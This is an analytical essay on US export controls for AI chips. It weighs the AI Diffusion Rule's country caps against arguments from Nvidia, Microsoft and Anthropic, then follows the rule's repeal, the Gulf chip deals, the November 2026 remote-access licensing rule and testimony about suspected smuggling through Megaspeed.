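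A capped country could have switched to Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, only if Huawei had chips to spare. Anthropic argued in April 2025 that Huawei was struggling to make them. Only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were made without defects, and Anthropic expected American-led restrictions on the most advanced chip-making machines to keep holding Chinese factories back. Huawei's newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had impressed the industry that January, reportedly thought that Chinese chips and software were years away from being viable alternatives.

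Chinese companies' orders also suggest that Huawei had few AI chips to export. Nvidia shipped them about a million H20s in 2024, and in early 2025 they ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before Washington restricted the chip. They would hardly have wanted so many of a deliberately weakened chip if Huawei could have supplied plenty of good ones, and a manufacturer that cannot satisfy its home market has little to export. They may also have wanted Nvidia's software, but buyers in countries such as Poland would have wanted it too. Huawei's exports do seem to have been small. American companies supplied nearly all the AI chips in the cloud data centres that Hawkins and colleagues studied.

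Huang answered that a weaker chip need not stop anyone. "If it doesn't work, you know, use two chips," he said, or four if two were not enough. He was talking about China, which he said had plenty of land and cheap power. The extra electricity would have been a bigger problem for Swiss or Polish buyers. Using two chips in place of one also makes a shortage worse, because Huawei would have had to produce twice as many.

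Huang also treated chips and models as interchangeable. He said the rule's "fundamental assumption" was that only the United States could provide AI, and that DeepSeek had shown this was false. But he also said that DeepSeek had built its model on Nvidia chips. A Brazilian company that had run out of Nvidia chips could not have replaced them with DeepSeek's model, because it would have needed chips to run the model.

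The prediction is more plausible over a longer period. Anthropic cites a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain in 2025 and 2026, more than any other country. Governments that expected years of rationing would have had reason to test Chinese hardware and adapt their software to it. The production figures date from spring 2025, just before the caps were due to take effect. They make a quick switch to Huawei unlikely, but they are a poor guide to what it could have exported by 2027.

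### Whether selling widely makes the United States safer

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang argued that the rule was "exactly wrong for America". He reasoned that when more people own Nvidia chips, more developers write programs for them, and better programs then attract more buyers and developers. A Chinese company with enough customers could start the same process, so Huang wanted American technology everywhere "before it's too late". The Cato Institute made a related case for spreading AI models, arguing that worldwide use produces data that helps developers improve them. By July 2025 the Trump administration had adopted much of this thinking. CNAS (2025) describes the administration's AI Action Plan as a shift from restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad.

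This explains well how Nvidia keeps its customers, but it is a less complete account of national security, which also depends on who has the chips and what they do with them. A chip smuggled to a Chinese military laboratory adds as much to the number of Nvidia chips in use as one in a Polish hospital.

The rule's defenders cared more about control. Heim stressed American influence over where AI spreads, and Biden's officials wanted time to prepare for each new generation of models. Anthropic also warned about smuggling through third countries, though one of its main examples is weak. It describes an operation that sent China 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million or about $226 each. Anthropic estimated that an H100 cost roughly $23,500, so these can hardly have been advanced AI chips. A more relevant case is in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme that, according to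 Anthropic, was meant to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

Smith agreed that diversion was a problem, so he wanted to keep the security standards. Guards, audits and customer checks deal with smuggling more directly than a limit on how many chips an honest buyer can have. The rule's exemption for small orders, which Anthropic wanted BIS to reduce, may even have been a bigger weakness than a higher cap would have been. Someone worried only about smuggling could reasonably have sided with Smith.

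The caps make more sense as a way to keep AI computing in the United States. Anthropic argued that there were not enough chips and electrical equipment to build at full speed both at home and abroad. It warned that without limits, Americans might depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had a similar concern. In a letter to two cabinet secretaries, they asked that any replacement for the rule keep its incentives for companies to build mostly at home (Warren and Rounds, 2025).

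Smith replied, in effect, that this would happen anyway. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and he argued that sales abroad helped pay for this investment. But that was one company's plan for one year, and cheap power or foreign subsidies could have changed it. Anthropic had its own commercial interest, since American AI developers were short of chips and would have faced less competition for them if BIS limited foreign buyers.

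Much of the disagreement is about timing. Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and believed that the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, delaying other countries by a year or two is worth a lot of lost sales. Huang told journalists at Computex that building the world's AI infrastructure would take five decades. On that timeline, it matters more whether customers still want American chips after the first few years, and a policy that drives them away looks like a mistake.

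### Independence for the buyer, loyalty for the seller

Huang expected the same chip sales to give other countries their own AI and to give Washington a world that runs on American technology. On the May earnings call, he praised Trump for wanting other countries to "build on top of American stacks instead of alternatives" (a stack is the chips, software and models that work together). Moments later, he said that countries had to build AI infrastructure just as they had built electricity and the internet.

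A government that buys a data centre to gain independence should want to be able to change suppliers later. But the American advantage Huang described depends on most buyers staying with American chips, because developers write software for the chips that most people already have. The more easily a country could move its work to Huawei's chips, the less its purchase would do for American leadership.

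A government that mainly wants to keep its records at home and have a model in its own language can get both from Nvidia and lose little by staying with American hardware. Smith avoided the difficulty by promising customers dependable access to American computing and saying little about independence.

Nvidia's offer is much less useful to a government that worries about Washington itself, and the AI Diffusion Rule gave governments good reason to worry. Poland found out in January 2025 that the United States could limit its chip supply without asking it first. Poland could buy as many Nvidia chips as possible before the next restriction, but it would need Washington's permission again to replace them.

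## What happened after the caps were dropped

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and that it would formally repeal and replace it. No country ever reached its cap, so there is no record of a capped country turning to Huawei or going without chips.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

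The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, notes that BIS issued two versions of the announcement. BIS had "announced" the repeal in one and "initiated" it in the other. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process and that the rule would remain in the Code until the process was finished.

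GAO accepted this, but decided in May 2026 that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury then advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was still legally in force, and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

The replacement was slow to arrive. In its regulatory agenda, the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Nine months later, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of a rule about renting chips over a network. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though BIS is accepting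 comments until 19 January 2027.

BIS removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips, and its claim of authority over foreign-made chips, whatever their destination. Because of that claim, Nvidia chips bought in Taiwan are still under American jurisdiction.

### The reasons officials gave

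In May 2025 the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to "maintain global AI dominance", according to GAO. The department also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks.

None of these reasons is based on a country's right to produce its own AI. The diplomatic reason comes closest, because Poland and Switzerland had complained about that ranking. But the department presented the ranking as a problem for American diplomacy, and an ally can resent a low ranking whether or not it wants a national data centre. Officials seem to have accepted that selling chips widely was good for America without endorsing sovereign AI.

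BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. It told companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership of their customers and to check customers' stated uses for the chips. Kharon read this as a narrower policy aimed at China. The policy left much of the checking to the sellers.

### The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Both Gulf states had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so even without the caps they were not free to buy and had to negotiate. They announced deals in the same week that BIS dropped the rule, and Stratechery asked Huang about the deals a week later.

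The United States and the Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies building there. If each chip had the GB200's TPP of 40,000, the yearly total would be:

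500,000 × 40,000 = 20,000,000,000 TPP

That is about 25 times what a country could have received over three years under the basic cap. G42's share alone would be about five times the cap every year. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain announced a first purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips and plans for several hundred thousand over five years.

The first US approvals for the two companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. At 40,000 TPP per chip, each approval comes to 1.4 billion TPP, which would have fitted under the doubled cap of 1.58 billion for governments that gave assurances.

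Some chips had already arrived by then, and an American company owned most of them. Microsoft disclosed that month that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates, and licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. The installed and licensed chips together equal about 26,000 H100s, or half the basic cap for one country.

The Emirates mainly gained computing capacity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres there and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Emirati ministries and businesses would have a lot of computing power nearby, but American companies would decide who else could use it and on what terms.

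G42 and Humain gained more control over the chips they bought for themselves. They can choose which models to run and which customers to serve, within the conditions of their licences, but the US government still controls their next purchase.

### The programme to export complete AI systems

Trump ordered a broader programme, the American AI Exports Program, in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government helps finance and promote those it selects. The companies still need export licences where the ordinary rules require them.

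One stated aim of Trump's order was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. But a complete package would probably make those countries more dependent on America, because a ministry that gets its chips, model and software from a single group of suppliers has more to replace if it later wants to switch.

How much control the buyer gains depends on the contract. A government has some room to act independently if it owns the building and the machines and can install its own model. If the American companies run the whole system as a service, the government is buying only computing capacity.

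### The licences BIS introduced in November 2026

The new rule is mainly about remote access, in which a customer in another country uses chips over a network. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions. BIS also made claims about whether some earlier rentals had been legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

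BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This threshold is low. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. BIS counts data centres that work as a linked group together, so an operator cannot avoid the licence by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future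 export restrictions".

The rule's other main control applies to whole countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

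BIS also restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states. Poland, Switzerland and India benefited from the change because they are outside those groups and have neither a cap nor a general licence requirement.

Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's description of it includes a limit on how many chips a country may import. The 12 million TPP threshold applies to a data centre or a linked group, and the seller needs a licence to exceed it. Whether this is more generous to the five countries than a cap depends on how many licences BIS grants. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian buyer could have expected approval until the country reached the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, but BIS's summary gives buyers no such figure to plan around.

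BIS also warned governments that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

### Two data centres in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each want to install 10,000 H100s near Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian company plans an AI factory of the kind Nvidia recommends, which would train a model in Malay and serve local hospitals and ministries. The American company plans to rent its chips to any customer.

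The Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence even if the company has no Chinese customers, while the American company's supplier may only have to report the shipment. That supplier would need a licence if it knew that more than about 760 of the chips, or 7.6%, would serve Chinese companies. Below that level, the American company could install its machines while its Malaysian competitor waited for a decision.

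The AI Diffusion Rule also favoured American companies, but it would have barred even the big cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country. BIS's summary of the new rule includes no equivalent limit. A Malaysian hospital might therefore be able to rent plenty of computing power, even though Malaysia would still need the US government's permission to own any.

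The security case for the difference is that American officials can inspect and punish a company based in the United States more easily than one based in Malaysia. But the exclusion depends on where the owner is headquartered, and the Malaysian company could have better guards and stricter customer checks than the American one. The rule is therefore particularly hard to reconcile with sovereign AI, since the same 10,000 chips in the same city may need a licence only because a Malaysian company owns them.

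### The evidence that chips reached China

Public evidence for diversion and remote access is stronger for some of the five countries than for others. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He did not document the reports or mention Indonesia or Brazil in his opening statement.

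The White House's top science official said in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to build its Kimi model, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). Even if true, this would not establish smuggling, because Moonshot could have rented the chips abroad or used the weaker ones Nvidia had legally sold in China.

The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia and is under investigation for smuggling them to China. It denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but was back in the job by the end of the month. On 1 December, he answered questions about Megaspeed under oath from two House committees.

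NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) describes the 253-page transcript of Huang's testimony. Huang testified that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing to support the smuggling claims. Nvidia nevertheless put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025. Huang said he learned of this only afterwards and did not know why. He also said that Nvidia follows the export laws and requires its customers to do so, but that there are "too many points of leakages" between the factory and the data centre.

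That last answer weakens Nvidia's case for relying on its own checks. If chips can go missing at many points after they leave Nvidia, visiting one customer's data centre is a limited safeguard. But the answer is a general remark about the supply chain, so it is not evidence either way about whether Megaspeed smuggled anything.

The committees' summaries are more damning than the testimony they describe. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) has a heading that says Huang "finally admits" diversion exists. According to the text below it, Huang said only that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not deny that it had occurred. This does not confirm any particular case, but it is a clear retreat from 2025, when he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what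 Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) also contrasts his testimony with years of confident assurances.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee says in a second summary, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), that Huang did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train models on Blackwells, the generation of chips that includes the GB200 and GB300, and that he thought selling Blackwells to China would be good for America. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's summary, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he accepted the need to fight smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. He could hold that view and still oppose the caps, as Microsoft's Brad Smith did.

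The administration that rejected worldwide caps was still worried enough about diversion to introduce licence requirements for five more countries. But the caps might not have prevented diversion, since 760 H100s rented to a Chinese company would have used only about 1.5% of Malaysia's allowance.

The timing also makes Megaspeed a poor test. The caps would have started to apply in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that year, so the caps could have affected at most a few months of its purchases. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, so his testimony does not show whether the company's orders would have approached Singapore's cap.
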